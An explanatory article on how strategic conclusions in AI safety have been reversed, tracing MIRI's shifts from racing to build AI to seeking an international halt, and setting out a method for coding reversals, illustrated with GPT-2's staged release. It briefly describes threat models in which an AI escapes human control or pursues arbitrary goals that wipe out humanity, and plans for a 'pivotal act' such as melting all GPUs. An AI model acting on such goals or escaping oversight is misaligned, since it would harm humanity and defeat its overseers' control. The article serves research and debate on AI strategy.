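# How often later discoveries reversed strategic conclusions in AI safety

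## What a reversed strategic conclusion is

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, including human extinction. Much of the work is technical, but the people involved also have to decide whether to build advanced AI themselves, speed it up, slow it down or leave it to others. A strategic conclusion is a claim about what people who want AI to go well should do, or about whether they should want more or less of something. Some strategic conclusions of the early 2000s have since been replaced by their opposites.

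The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has reversed its strategy about as completely as anyone. Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. According to MIRI's January 2024 strategy update, the original goal was to reach smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, on the assumption that greater intelligence brings greater morality. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) gave a further reason for haste. He thought nanotechnology was the technology most likely to wipe out humanity, and he wanted AI to arrive before it, by 2010 and preferably by 2005. The 2024 update committed MIRI to seeking an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI.

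A strategic conclusion is reversed when people with the same aim come to favour the opposite action, or give the action up. MIRI went from wanting advanced AI sooner to wanting work on it stopped, and throughout it wanted humanity to come safely through the arrival of such machines. Its early position was not simply to accelerate, since its first tax filings gave its purpose as creating a "Friendly, self-improving" AI, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a wiki chronology. The halt it now wants would be drastic. The draft treaty outlined in MIRI's *Summary* (2026) would ban training any AI system with more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, and by 2025 developers had already trained about thirty models with over ten times that amount, beginning with GPT-4.

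### Forecasts and technical findings

Strategic conclusions rest on forecasts and technical findings, which can be wrong in their own ways. A forecast is a claim about what will happen and when. For example, in autumn 2023 MIRI polled most of its researchers on when artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with the full range of human abilities, would arrive. The median answer was nine years and the mean 14.6, with one outlier at 52. A technical finding is a claim about how AI systems work or how the technology develops. For example, in December 2025 the MIRI Technical Governance Team published an analysis suggesting that better methods might cut the computing power needed to match an existing level of performance by a factor of 60 each year, which is called "catch-up" algorithmic progress.

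Either sort of claim can change without changing the strategy. If AGI comes four years earlier than the median MIRI researcher expected, a halt becomes more urgent, but the case for it doesn't reverse. If catch-up progress really is 60-fold, a fixed ceiling on training runs stops being effective within a year or so, because developers can build increasingly capable models below it. MIRI foresaw that problem in general terms and added restrictions on research to its treaty, while still calling for a halt. A strategy can also change when forecasts don't. Yudkowsky abandoned his early view around 2003 because he decided that intelligence does not entail morality, which didn't depend on any change in timelines.

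### Crucial considerations

The usual term for an idea with that effect is "crucial consideration", which comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, author of *Superintelligence* (2014). In his July 2014 talk *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, he described it as one that "would overturn the conclusions we would otherwise reach" about where to direct effort. He gave the example of a hiker who is working out how much water to pour away to travel faster, then notices that the magnet in the compass has come loose. The needle may point anywhere, so all the careful tuning of the route was worthless.

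Bostrom also offered a tighter version for people who try to maximise some fixed standard of value. They pursue a high-level subgoal, such as getting a technology early, because they expect it to serve that standard. A crucial consideration radically changes the expected value of achieving the subgoal. In symbols, write V for the standard and G for the subgoal, and let

D = E[V | G] − E[V | not G]

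be the difference that achieving G is expected to make. If D is positive, people should want G. A new consideration that turns D negative produces a reversal in the full sense, and one that shrinks D to almost nothing gives them reason to drop G. But a consideration that makes D ten times larger also fits Bostrom's definition, and it reverses nothing. Crucial considerations and reversals overlap, then, without being the same set. Nor does every reversal need a clever new argument behind it. In MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) the staff traced their turn toward a halt to two shifts in outlook: they had grown more pessimistic that anyone would solve alignment (making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend) in time, and relatively more hopeful about agreements between governments.

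The standard has to be fixed because conclusions reached by different standards can both hold, as two of Bostrom's do. In 2014 he leaned toward wanting AI somewhat later than it would otherwise come, judging by what would reduce existential risk, the risk of permanently losing humanity's future. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) judged timing from the standpoint of people now alive, who will die of other causes without help from superintelligence. For many settings of his models, the best course was to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before full deployment. When he posted the paper online, Bostrom warned that he had set aside the perspective of minimising existential risk, which would also have to count in any overall judgement.

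### The nanotechnology ladder

Bostrom used the term "deliberation ladder" for a series of crucial considerations that concern the same subgoal but support opposite conclusions about it. His main example was whether to put more money into nanotechnology, in the ambitious sense of machinery that builds things with atomic precision. He wrote "X-Tech" instead on the slides for the talk because the pattern also fits other technologies with large benefits and large dangers.

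| Argument added | Answer |
|---|---|
| The technology promises gains in medicine, manufacturing and clean energy. | Fund it |
| It could also yield new weapons of mass destruction. | Do not fund it |
| Someone will develop it anyway, and irresponsible people will do so if responsible people hold back. | Fund it |
| The responsible side is already ahead, so more money only leaves less time to prepare for the dangers. | Do not add funding |
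| Serious preparation starts only once a massive project is under way, and a project that starts earlier takes longer. | Push as hard as possible |
| Superintelligence or ubiquitous surveillance could remove the danger if it came first. | Oppose extra funding |
| Opposition would antagonise scientists whose cooperation is worth more than any effect on the budget. | Do not oppose it |

The argument about preparation, which Bostrom credited to Eric Drexler's book *Engines of Creation*, is the least intuitive, and some invented numbers help to explain it. Suppose a project launched today would take twenty years, while one launched ten years from now, from a higher technological base, would take twelve. Waiting would then delay the technology from year 20 to year 22. This gives people two more years to prepare if they prepare steadily from now on, but cuts their preparation from twenty years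 to twelve if they prepare seriously only while a project is running. The arguments for and against waiting therefore rest on the same arrival dates but different assumptions about when people start to take the technology seriously.

The argument about sequence depends on the idea that superintelligence could deal with the dangers of nanotechnology, while nanotechnology would do nothing about the dangers of superintelligence. Let s be the chance that superintelligence ends in catastrophe and n the chance that nanotechnology does. If superintelligence comes first, humanity survives with probability 1 − s. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity has to get through both, with probability (1 − n)(1 − s). If s is 20 percent and n is 10 percent, the chance of survival is 80 percent with superintelligence first and 72 percent with nanotechnology first.

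Yudkowsky had wanted the same order in 2000, but proposed to get it by speeding up AI, whereas Bostrom would have held nanotechnology back. The difference matters because rushing AI could raise s. In the example, if haste pushes s above 28 percent, a hurried superintelligence is worse than nanotechnology followed by a careful one. Bostrom allowed in the talk that someone who expected nanotechnology to cause extinction soon might want to try "the AI wildcard" as early as possible. So the same premise about sequence supported opposite conclusions about AI, depending on how close nanotechnology seemed and how much haste would add to the risk. The premise also assumes that humanity must face the risk from superintelligence sooner or later. That assumption would not apply while an effective halt of the kind MIRI now proposes was in force.

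The ladder shows that each answer can look well supported until the next argument turns up, and that running out of arguments is different from having reached the last one. Bostrom asked his audience how much confidence the present answer deserves if further steps may exist. But the ladder is weak evidence that strategic thinking about technology is hopelessly unstable. Bostrom picked each argument because it changed the answer and left out the many that would only have confirmed it, so nobody can use the table to estimate how often reversals happen. The question also changes on the way down. Someone can consistently believe that extra funding is harmful and that a small group would be foolish to campaign against it. And all of this is deliberation that one person could get through in an afternoon, whereas MIRI built an organisation on its first answer.

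### Why the answers may flip often

Bostrom gave four explanations for why ladders like this occur. He framed them for utilitarians, who count the welfare of everyone, including those in the very distant future. He contrasted utilitarians with people pursuing an ordinary good life.

The most persuasive explanation is about feedback. Billions of people have tried to raise families and build careers and have seen the results, and evolution has probably fitted human preferences to goals that humans can manage, but nobody has experience of steering a civilisation past the invention of superintelligence. This explanation doesn't require a utilitarian premise, and it applies to anyone whose plans depend on an event that has never happened.

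The goal itself may also be hard to understand. A utilitarian who gives some probability to an infinite universe does not know how to add up the value in it. This matters less for AI safety than for utilitarianism in general, because people who disagree about infinite ethics can agree that they would rather not go extinct. But AI safety still involves unfamiliar stakes in milder forms, as in the difference between Bostrom's two answers on timing.

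His remaining explanations are about the period. Humanity may be close enough to a turning point in its history to see some of what will shape the future, but too far from it to see how to respond. Thinkers had also recently acquired new tools of analysis, which kept producing discoveries because nobody had yet exhausted them. If he is right, reversals should become rarer as the tools yield less and real AI systems supply some of the missing feedback. A rate measured on the conclusions of 2000 to 2014 would then overstate the risk that a conclusion drawn today will be reversed. It is hard to say by how much, because the most important conclusions are about systems more powerful than those now providing feedback.

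Grantmakers who had to act on such conclusions described a similar difficulty. Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025) was for years a leading funder of AI safety work. In *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, its staff reported "sign uncertainty" about many intermediate goals, meaning they did not know whether reaching those goals would be good or bad for society in the long run. They often passed over a goal for this reason, and they funded research on which goals were worth pursuing. In *A personal take on longtermist AI governance*, one of the funder's grantmakers listed the same lack of clarity among the main bottlenecks to spending more. These reports show that well-informed people had doubts, but doubt about whether a goal is good or bad is not yet a reversal.

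### What depends on the rate

Much of this was speculation until three companies began making business decisions about it. DeepMind is a London laboratory that Google bought in 2014. OpenAI, founded in 2015, makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees started in 2021, makes the Claude models. All three companies continued developing AI after their chief executives signed a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

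AI systems are now very capable. MIRI's June newsletter, *Announcing* (2026), noted that an OpenAI model had solved a well-known open problem in mathematics associated with Paul Erdős. But no system is yet a superintelligence, which *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003) defines as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. Strategy also remains unsettled. That June, MIRI was still campaigning for a global halt, and it quoted a statement from Anthropic that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing. By September, the think tank RAND was advising the United States to preserve its freedom of action because so much about the path to superintelligence is unknown, according to *Import AI 473* (Clark, 2026).

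How much weight such advice deserves depends partly on how often strategic conclusions fail. Bostrom listed the "pessimistic metainduction" among the open problems on his slides. This argument from the philosophy of science holds that because successful theories of the past turned out to be false, present scientists should expect the same of some of theirs. Applying it to strategy requires an estimate of how often conclusions are reversed. People can act on today's conclusions more or less as they stand if one in fifty is reversed within a decade, but they should treat them as more tentative if the figure is one in three. A reversal does not prove that the later view is correct. The past rate is a starting point for the estimate, since today's conclusions may be more reliable than those of 2000.

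The chance of reversal matters most when an action is permanent. Suppose an action gains 10 units if the conclusion behind it is right and loses 10 if the opposite is true. Someone certain of the conclusion values the action at 10. With a 30 percent chance that the conclusion is backwards, the expected value falls to 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4. If the person could undo the action on learning of the mistake, and so lose only 2, the expected value would be 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 2 = 6.4. Permanence therefore lowers the expected value by 2.4 units, which someone who ignores the chance of reversal would overlook.

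Building a superintelligence that escapes human control is the clearest example of a permanent act. MIRI's draft treaty provides for a review every three years and allows withdrawal at twelve months' notice, so governments could legally change their minds. But delay also has irreversible effects, because people would die during a halt of diseases that a well-behaved superintelligence might have cured. Those deaths are largely why Bostrom's 2026 models favoured speed.

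## Rules for deciding what counts as a reversal

Anyone who wants to know how often strategic conclusions fail first has to decide which changes of mind to count. A procedure that other people can repeat needs seven steps:

1. Find a dated text in which someone states the conclusion.
2. Record who held it and how widely others shared it.
3. Write down its aim, the recommended action and the main premise.
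4. Find the later text in which the holder changes it.
5. Classify the outcome as held, weakened, reversed, reversed and restored, or disputed.
6. Classify the trigger, which is whatever brought the change about.
7. Ask whether the decisive argument was already available when the holder drew the conclusion.

Two people should code each case separately and then compare their entries, because they will sometimes disagree even after reading the same documents.

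### Finding and describing the conclusion

Studies of reversals in medicine can usually start from a published trial, but people have recorded their strategic conclusions about AI in blog posts, interviews and mailing lists, and memory is a poor substitute for the original. In *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, Wei Dai argued that MIRI's plan around 2013 had been to build a world-altering AI itself. One commenter, who had spent several hours a week with MIRI researchers for about a decade, remembered the plan as doing technical research, building up a field and improving the judgement of important decision-makers. Other commenters then found a video and documents from 2001 that supported Dai, who had already softened the description of the plan after earlier objections. Dai remarked that it now took hard-to-find evidence to establish something everyone in that community knew twelve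 years earlier.

A text that reverses a conclusion can be harder to find than the one that stated it, because people drop a subject more often than they announce a change of mind. If a coder finds no reversal, they should record the date the holder last stated the conclusion and treat its status after that as unknown. Counting silence as agreement would make conclusions seem to last longer than they do.

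The description of the action should include any conditions the holder attached. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, for example, OpenAI wrote that it would significantly change its plans for continuous deployment if the balance between the benefits and harms of releasing models shifted. If the balance shifted and OpenAI slowed down, it would be following its conclusion, but a coder who had written down only "deploy continuously" would record a reversal. However, OpenAI named no measurement that would show the balance had shifted, so it could describe almost any later conduct as consistent with the plan. The description should therefore also note whether an outsider could tell that a condition had been met.

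### Outcomes

| Outcome | When to use it |
|---|---|
| Held | The holder still recommends the action for the same aim, or stopped because a condition stated at the outset came true. |
| Weakened | The holder still recommends the action, but with less confidence, in fewer cases or at a later time. |
| Reversed | The holder has the same aim but now recommends the opposite action, or has given the action up. |
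| Reversed and restored | The holder reversed the conclusion and later returned to it. |
| Disputed | Informed people disagree about what the holder concluded or whether it changed, and the documents do not settle the matter. |

A conclusion that someone reversed and later restored counts as a reversal if the question is whether the holder ever changed course, but not if a coder compares only the first and last positions. People who act on strategic advice should count it, because restoring the conclusion would not undo an irreversible step taken in the meantime.

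It is hardest to tell a weakened conclusion from a reversed one when someone was right about a danger but wrong about its date. Jack Clark, who helped OpenAI decide how to release its language model GPT-2, looked back five years later on some "very confident claims" from 2019 in *Import AI 375* (Clark, 2024). *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) highlights his comparison with financial trading, where someone can have the right idea about the future and still be unlikely to get the timing right. An error of timing only weakens a conclusion if the recommended action can wait, but reverses it if the action made sense only at that moment.

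### Triggers

A new argument, new evidence, changed circumstances or changed incentives can trigger a reversal. Yudkowsky's realisation that intelligence does not entail morality was a new argument, since it didn't depend on any observation. New evidence is an observation that bears on the original premise, such as a search for misuse that finds none. When circumstances change, the old conclusion may have been right for its time. When incentives change, whoever holds the conclusion has something different to gain or lose, whatever its merits.

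Circumstances and incentives often change together. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which describes how it monitors models for catastrophic dangers. According to Fortune (2025), the company would now consider releasing a model that posed a "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one, whereas it had previously ruled out releasing anything above "medium risk". A rival's release changes the circumstances, because withholding a model prevents less harm once people can get a comparable one elsewhere, and it also changes the incentives, because the company would lose more customers by withholding its own. A company has reason to give the public-spirited explanation even if the commercial one is true, so coders should record the trigger that the holder states and the one they infer in separate fields.

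The trigger also determines what a reversal is evidence of. Reversals caused by new arguments or new evidence show how reliable the original reasoning was. A plan dropped because a competitor moved first may have been well reasoned, but someone estimating how long a current plan will last should still count it as a reversal.

### Whether the reversal was foreseeable

A reversal is foreseeable if its decisive argument was available when the holder drew the conclusion. This depends on whether someone had already stated the argument in a dated text and whether the argument would have been enough to reverse the conclusion without later evidence.

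Dai's essay applies the test well. Dai accepted that MIRI changed course mainly because of new evidence about the technical difficulty of alignment, but maintained that earlier arguments had been sufficient. One was that a small team could never be confident enough that it had found every hidden problem to justify switching its system on. Dai also quoted a 2004 message in which he had urged the organisation to put more resources into publicising the dangers of unsafe AI, which largely answers the question about dates.

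It is less clear whether the old arguments were sufficient. One commenter objected that MIRI's supporters had always seen the plan as very bad but thought every alternative was worse. If so, a list of its defects could not have changed their minds. To be sufficient, an argument has to show that an alternative known at the time was better. Dai also conceded that one concept in the essay was new, though the general idea behind it was old. Foreseeability therefore needs three grades: stated in print, derivable from what people knew, and not available. The main total should count only arguments already stated in print as foreseeable, because nearly anything looks derivable after the event.

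Even the strict version favors critics, because most important conclusions attract objections of every kind, and one of them will usually resemble the argument that eventually prevailed. When a reversal counts as foreseeable, a better answer was available, but a reasonable person might not have identified it.

### Choices that change the total

Reversals by individuals are easier to identify than reversals by a field, because individuals put their views in writing under their own names. In 2019 Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, announced that he would publish a copy of GPT-2, then decided not to after talking to other researchers. That is a complete reversal with a date and a reason. But the field had no settled view for him to overturn. The online magazine The Gradient ran both *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* and *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their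 Full Language Model*. Counting reversals by fields is more useful to a newcomer who wants to know whether to trust a consensus, but there is seldom an official statement of a field's view, and whoever does the counting has to decide how many people make a consensus.

Suppose ten people advocate an action and three of them change their minds. Counting individuals gives three reversals out of ten, while counting the field by majority gives none out of one. If six change their minds, the results are six out of ten and one out of one. Counting individuals therefore raises the number of reversals but can raise or lower their share. It also counts a joint decision several times. OpenAI's original announcement of GPT-2 lists seven names, for example, but seven entries would not be seven independent tests of strategic judgement.

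A coder must also decide whether to count changes in what people said, what they did, or both. Conduct takes resources and is hard to reinterpret afterwards, so it is good evidence of what an organisation really concluded. But organisations also change their conduct because they run short of money or staff leave. By counting changes in conduct, a coder can find policies that people dropped without announcing it, but can also mistake a later stage of a plan for a change of plan. Counting changes in statements includes people who changed their minds and stayed in the same job. Requiring a change in both gives the smallest total.

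It matters just as much whether a reversal is defined as a change in the premise or in the action. When OpenAI loosened its rule on critical risks, it abandoned an action without any finding that such models had become safer. A premise can also weaken while the action continues. By November 2019, other groups had released language models larger than GPT-2, so holding GPT-2 back protected much less than it had in February. OpenAI still kept to its timetable for releasing the model in stages, to give other developers a complete test case.

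In an invented list of twenty conclusions, there are four cases where the premise failed and the holders gave up the action. In three others, they gave up the action although the premise had not failed, and in two, the premise failed but they continued the action.

| What counts as a reversal | Reversals out of 20 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Premise failed and action given up | 4 | 20% |
| Premise failed | 6 | 30% |
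| Action given up | 7 | 35% |
| Either one | 9 | 45% |

The main count should be of named people and organisations that changed the action they recommended, with their statements checked against their conduct. The test is the recommended action because that is what people commit money and careers to. Failed premises should go in a separate column, since a premise that fails without affecting the recommendation today may still overturn it later.

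### GPT-2 under two rules

The release of GPT-2 was part of a longer debate about how openly to develop AI. OpenAI announced the model, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), in *Better language models and their implications* on 14 February 2019. It published a much smaller version but withheld the full model, the training code and the dataset, saying that people might use large language models to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text at scale. OpenAI called the decision an experiment, said it was not sure the decision was right, and promised to discuss the strategy again in six months.

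OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in May and August, and the full model in November. Meanwhile, its partners at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of the model's text out of ten. The May, August and November versions scored 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91, so the full model was only slightly more credible than the August version. Partners at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. But Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, reported minimal evidence of actual misuse and judged that the threat from less skilled attackers was less immediate than they had thought. They also noted that capable groups could build their own copies whatever OpenAI did.

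The dispute began in March 2025 with OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*. OpenAI wrote that it used to expect AGI to arrive as a "discontinuous moment", when systems would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. On that view, the only way to prepare is to practise by treating present systems with more caution than their abilities warrant, which OpenAI said it had done with GPT-2. It now expects continuous progress and favours "iterative deployment", releasing systems and learning from their use.

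Miles Brundage, who worked on the GPT-2 decision and later led OpenAI's policy research, accused the company of rewriting history. He called the GPT-2 release "100% consistent" with iterative deployment and denied that a belief in discontinuous AGI had motivated any part of it (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*).

The documents from 2019 mostly support Brundage. OpenAI's announcement was about misuse and did not mention a sudden arrival of AGI. In 80,000 Hours' *Askell, Brundage & Clark on whether policy has a hope*, an interview recorded on the day of the announcement, Brundage said the decision was made explicitly because of concerns about misuse. He also called it antiquated to think of AI as unimportant until it suddenly becomes a huge deal, and saw growing evidence of a "more sort of gradual world". *On the Opportunities and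 Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), which predates the dispute, gives a consistent account of the motive, in which OpenAI hoped to buy time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt.

Brundage still overstated the case. In February, OpenAI did not announce a series of larger releases, and it first used the term "staged release" in its May update. MIT Technology Review reported at the time that OpenAI had "revised its stance" that month. The February announcement quoted the company's charter, in which it had predicted that safety concerns would reduce its publishing in future, and presented GPT-2 as a possible early instance. This suggests OpenAI was practicing for more dangerous systems, but that would make sense whether progress is sudden or gradual, so it does little to support OpenAI's later account. Brundage was also only one of seven authors, and some of the others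 may have thought about AGI in the way the company now describes.

Whether the case counts as a reversal depends on which account a coder accepts. A contemporary-text rule requires the conclusion and premise to appear in documents from the time, while under a later-account rule the coder accepts the holder's own description of what it used to believe.

| Field | Contemporary-text rule | Later-account rule |
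|---|---|---|
| Aim | Limit misuse of language models | Bring about AGI safely |
| Action | Hold back the full model for now, study misuse and review the decision | Treat present systems with outsized caution |
| Main premise | Immediate release would make large-scale abuse easier | AGI will arrive suddenly |
| Later text | Release report, November 2019 | Safety statement, March 2025 |
| Outcome | Weakened | Reversed |
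| Trigger | New evidence and changed circumstances | Unstated; perhaps new evidence or changed incentives |
| Foreseeable | In part | Yes |
| Reversals counted | 0 | 1 |

"Weakened" is the right entry under the contemporary-text rule because OpenAI became less worried about immediate misuse but kept recommending staged release. In August 2019, OpenAI said staged release, combined with sharing models with research partners, was likely to be a foundation of responsible publication. But the result depends on how the action is worded. A coder who shortened it to "withhold the full GPT-2" would find a reversal within nine months in the same documents.

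On foreseeability, the argument that others could copy GPT-2 was available from the start, since OpenAI made it in the February announcement. A day later, *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) made a case for releasing the model, but declined to say whether OpenAI should have done so. Nobody in February, however, could have known the results of nine months of monitoring. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz similarly argued in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* that the concerns look silly only in hindsight, and that a gradual release exists to test such concerns while it is still possible to stop. The later-account rule gives a simpler answer, because Brundage stated the gradual view on the day of the announcement.

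The premise in OpenAI's later account is also unclear. In *A response to OpenAI's “How we think about safety and alignment”*, MIRI called the company's message about the expected pace of AGI development confusing and asked what the change from "discontinuous" to "continuous" meant. A coder cannot establish that evidence refuted a premise without knowing what would have counted against it.

The texts written at the time deserve more weight because their authors did not yet have a stake in the argument of 2025. A single entry for GPT-2 should still read "disputed", with a note that the evidence leans against a reversal. Disputed cases turn a single rate into a range. If three of the other thirteen conclusions in the invented list were disputed, the share of actions given up would be between 35 and 50 percent.

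### A blank record

| Field | How to fill it in | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | Author, title and date | |
| Holder | Person, organisation or field | |
| Support at the time | Named supporters and opponents | |
| Aim | What the holder wanted to achieve | |
| Recommended action | Include conditions, duration and any review date | |
| Main premise | Include what would count against it | |
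| Later text | Author, title and date, or the date of the last restatement | |
| Conduct | What the holder did before and after the change | |
| Outcome for the action | Held, weakened, reversed, reversed and restored, or disputed | |
| Outcome for the premise | Stands, weakened, refuted or unclear | |
| Stated trigger | New argument, new evidence, changed circumstances or changed incentives | |
| Inferred trigger | The same options, with the evidence for the inference | |
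| Earliest text with the decisive argument | Author, title and date | |
| Foreseeable | Stated in print, derivable or not available | |
| Result under other rules | Each rule that would change the outcome | |
| Disagreement between coders | The field concerned and both answers | |

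## Whether to build advanced AI, leave it to others or slow it down

MIRI is a natural first case for these rules because it has existed since 2000 and its staff have written down most of their changes of mind. It began by wanting AI sooner. Then, for about twenty years, its leaders hoped that somebody careful would build a safe AI before anybody else built a dangerous one. After that, it wanted a halt.

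### As fast as possible

In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky proposed to build a "seed AI", a program that would start out less intelligent than a person but could repeatedly redesign itself, using its improved abilities each time. He chose AI by estimating when each rival technology would arrive if nobody intervened. He expected nanotechnology around 2010, AI in 2020, and uploading (copying a human mind into a computer) in 2040. He thought money and programmers might bring AI forward by ten years, but that bringing uploading forward by thirty was basically impossible. Since he expected nanotechnological weapons to destroy the world, he argued that humanity could not be picky about how it got a superintelligence. He also wanted supporters to oppose regulation of AI and to evade any that passed, if necessary by moving the project to Australia or China.

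Within months Yudkowsky had dropped much of the plan's method, which relied on open-source volunteers and a new commercial industry. After MIRI was founded, he decided that a private team could design the seed AI. He also began to work on the AI's goals, and in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) he described how to design a benevolent AI. He meant this as a precaution at the time. In *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008), he recalled that he had not known whether a superintelligence could devote itself to something as pointless as making paperclips.

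He settled the question while writing a science-fiction story about a physical effect that allowed only certain outcomes to happen. Comparing this imaginary effect with human intelligence and natural selection, he saw all of them as cases of an "optimization process", which steers the future into a narrow range of possibilities. An AI of this kind needs a model that links actions to outcomes and a utility function that scores the outcomes. In symbols, it chooses the action a with the highest value of

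Σ P(o | a) × U(o),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes o, P is the probability the model gives to each, and U is its score. Greater intelligence improves the estimates in P, but U can be anything, so a very intelligent machine can pursue any goal. When he applied this to the goal system he had designed in 1997, he concluded that it would have wiped out humanity and turned everything within reach into general-purpose tools, with nothing to use them for.

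The old plan depended on every sufficiently intelligent machine being moral, so a single kind of exception was enough to make it fail, even if, as one reader objected, not all minds work by maximising a utility function.

Yudkowsky's *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008) describes his decision in late 2002 to stop and build nothing until he knew it was safe. He had previously answered calls for caution by pointing out that less careful projects would finish first. He now thought that even the best available project could kill everyone, because the difficulty of the problem doesn't depend on how good the competitors are.

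A new argument triggered this reversal, although its date is uncertain and the records only partly support Yudkowsky's account. He published that account six years later and warned that he wasn't sure of the order of events or the years. A commenter who remembered the period put most of the change about a year earlier than he did. The purpose stated in MIRI's tax filings stayed the same until 2007, so someone classifying this case from the filings alone would find no change. In 2003 MIRI cancelled Flare, a programming language it had started developing to help build the AI. That fits his account, but the chronology in Timelines gives no reason for the cancellation.

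The general argument was much older than the plan. David Hume had argued in 1739 that reason alone does not supply goals. But that argument alone wouldn't have reversed the conclusion in 2000, because if nanotechnology was about to destroy humanity anyway, even a superintelligence with a modest chance of being benevolent was worth rushing to build. Yudkowsky also had to work out that his own design had practically no chance of being benevolent, so the case is graded "derivable".

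### A Friendly AI, then a smaller one

MIRI still intended for someone to build advanced AI. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed that the AI should aim at roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought further. People at MIRI later called this type of AI a "sovereign" because it would act on its own judgement over humanity's whole future.

MIRI's official purpose moved away from building advanced AI over the following decade. According to Timelines, from 2007 the purpose stated in its filings was to develop safe AGI, and from 2010 it was to develop "the theory and particulars" of safe AI. From 2013 it was to ensure that smarter-than-human intelligence had a positive impact, and to build such an intelligence only "as necessary". MIRI's actions didn't always match this shift. In 2008, when Ben Goertzel was its director of research, it gave a grant that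 helped to found OpenCog, an open-source project he led to build AGI. It was odd to fund such a project if nobody yet knew how to make AGI safe.

One commenter in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* recalled, with some uncertainty, that MIRI deliberately switched to a smaller target around 2016. Instead of trying to design a sovereign first, it would aim for the first powerful AI to be a limited one that obeyed its operators and carried out a single decisive task, which MIRI called a "pivotal act". The task had to be large enough to stop anyone else from building a dangerous AI, so that people could take their time over the harder job of designing a sovereign. A researcher who worked at MIRI at the time remembered discussions of melting all the world's graphics processors, the chips that train AI systems. When this researcher suggested using AI to earn billions of dollars, colleagues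 answered that the act would have to be much bigger.

The new plan depended on a sudden takeoff, because a limited, heavily restricted AI would be less efficient than an unrestricted one and could be decisive only if its makers were far ahead of everybody else. The recommendation was still that a careful group should build a powerful AI first, but it should give the AI a narrower job and postpone the rest. The right entry is therefore "weakened". MIRI set out the limited-AI plan publicly in its fundraising and strategy update of November 2017. The reason for the change is less clear, but it was probably the difficulty of specifying a sovereign's goals.

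### The confidential programme and the turn to policy

In 2017 MIRI began a new research programme that involved much more engineering, and the next year it stopped publishing most of its results by default, partly because it feared they would help people build dangerous systems. In December 2020 Nate Soares, then its executive director, wrote that the programme had "largely failed". He and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort, and they had nothing to replace it with.

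In 2023, MIRI's leaders turned from seeking a technical solution to seeking an international halt. They had long thought a technical solution was the better hope, even though no one had made much progress on one, because the obstacles to a halt seemed so obvious. Then GPT-4 impressed some of them more than they had expected, which made them think AGI might need few further discoveries or none. Politicians and the public also took the danger more seriously than MIRI's leaders had expected. Yudkowsky's article in TIME calling for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs was the magazine's most visited page for a week.

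MIRI made policy and communications its priority and kept some research going. One staff member disagreed, arguing that research was still what MIRI did best in the longer term. But Soares and Yudkowsky had come to think that humanity, at its current level of ability, should not even attempt technical alignment, which is close to the opposite of what MIRI had worked toward since 2003.

| Conclusion | Period | Outcome | Trigger | Decisive argument available at the start? |
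|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible | 2000 to about 2003 | Reversed | New argument | Derivable |
| Build a Friendly AI to shape the whole future | About 2001 to 2016 | Weakened | Unclear; probably new evidence | Not applicable |
| Solve alignment so that a careful group can build a limited AI first | About 2016 to 2023 | Reversed | New evidence and changed circumstances | Disputed |
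| Put the main effort into confidential engineering research | 2017 to 2020 | Reversed | New evidence | Not available |
| Seek an international halt | Since 2023 | Held; restated in 2026 | None | Not applicable |

Three of the five rows are reversals. But the confidential programme was MIRI's way of getting to a limited AI, so its failure and the turn to policy are two stages of one change of mind. Counting them as one gives two reversals out of four, which is the better figure for the main count. Comparing only MIRI's first and last positions gives one reversal.

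### Dai's case against the plan

Wei Dai argued that racing to build Friendly AI was a bad plan even if alignment was easy (*Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*). This challenges the usual defence of the plan, which is that nobody could have known how hard alignment would be, so the plan was worth trying in case alignment was easy.

One problem was that to build a sovereign, the team would have had to settle questions of metaethics, such as what makes a moral claim true, on which professional philosophers disagree. Even if the engineering had been easy, a machine built on wrong answers would have acted on them efficiently.

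Dai's point about hidden problems, which the coding rules used as a test of foreseeability, is a dilemma. A small team that was careful enough would never have been sure enough to switch the machine on, so the plan was pointless, and a team that switched it on anyway would have been reckless. Dai compared the task with cryptography, where researchers have published proofs that a system is secure and someone has found a false assumption years later, even though the whole field was free to look for errors. MIRI would have had a harder problem, fewer reviewers and a need for secrecy.

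Success would also have given a few people the power to change or destroy the world, which most of humanity would not have agreed to if asked. Dai argued that the plan did harm before anything was built, because it inspired DeepMind and OpenAI to join the race and made it harder for people who wanted a pause to be heard.

These arguments apply to different stages. The dilemma is a reason not to launch the machine, which MIRI never came close to doing. MIRI planned to understand the problem first, so when it failed to, it had lost mostly time. Dai called this lucky, and thought MIRI would have had a high chance of destroying the world if its ideas had come closer to working. Only the argument about inspiring others concerns damage that has allegedly already been done.

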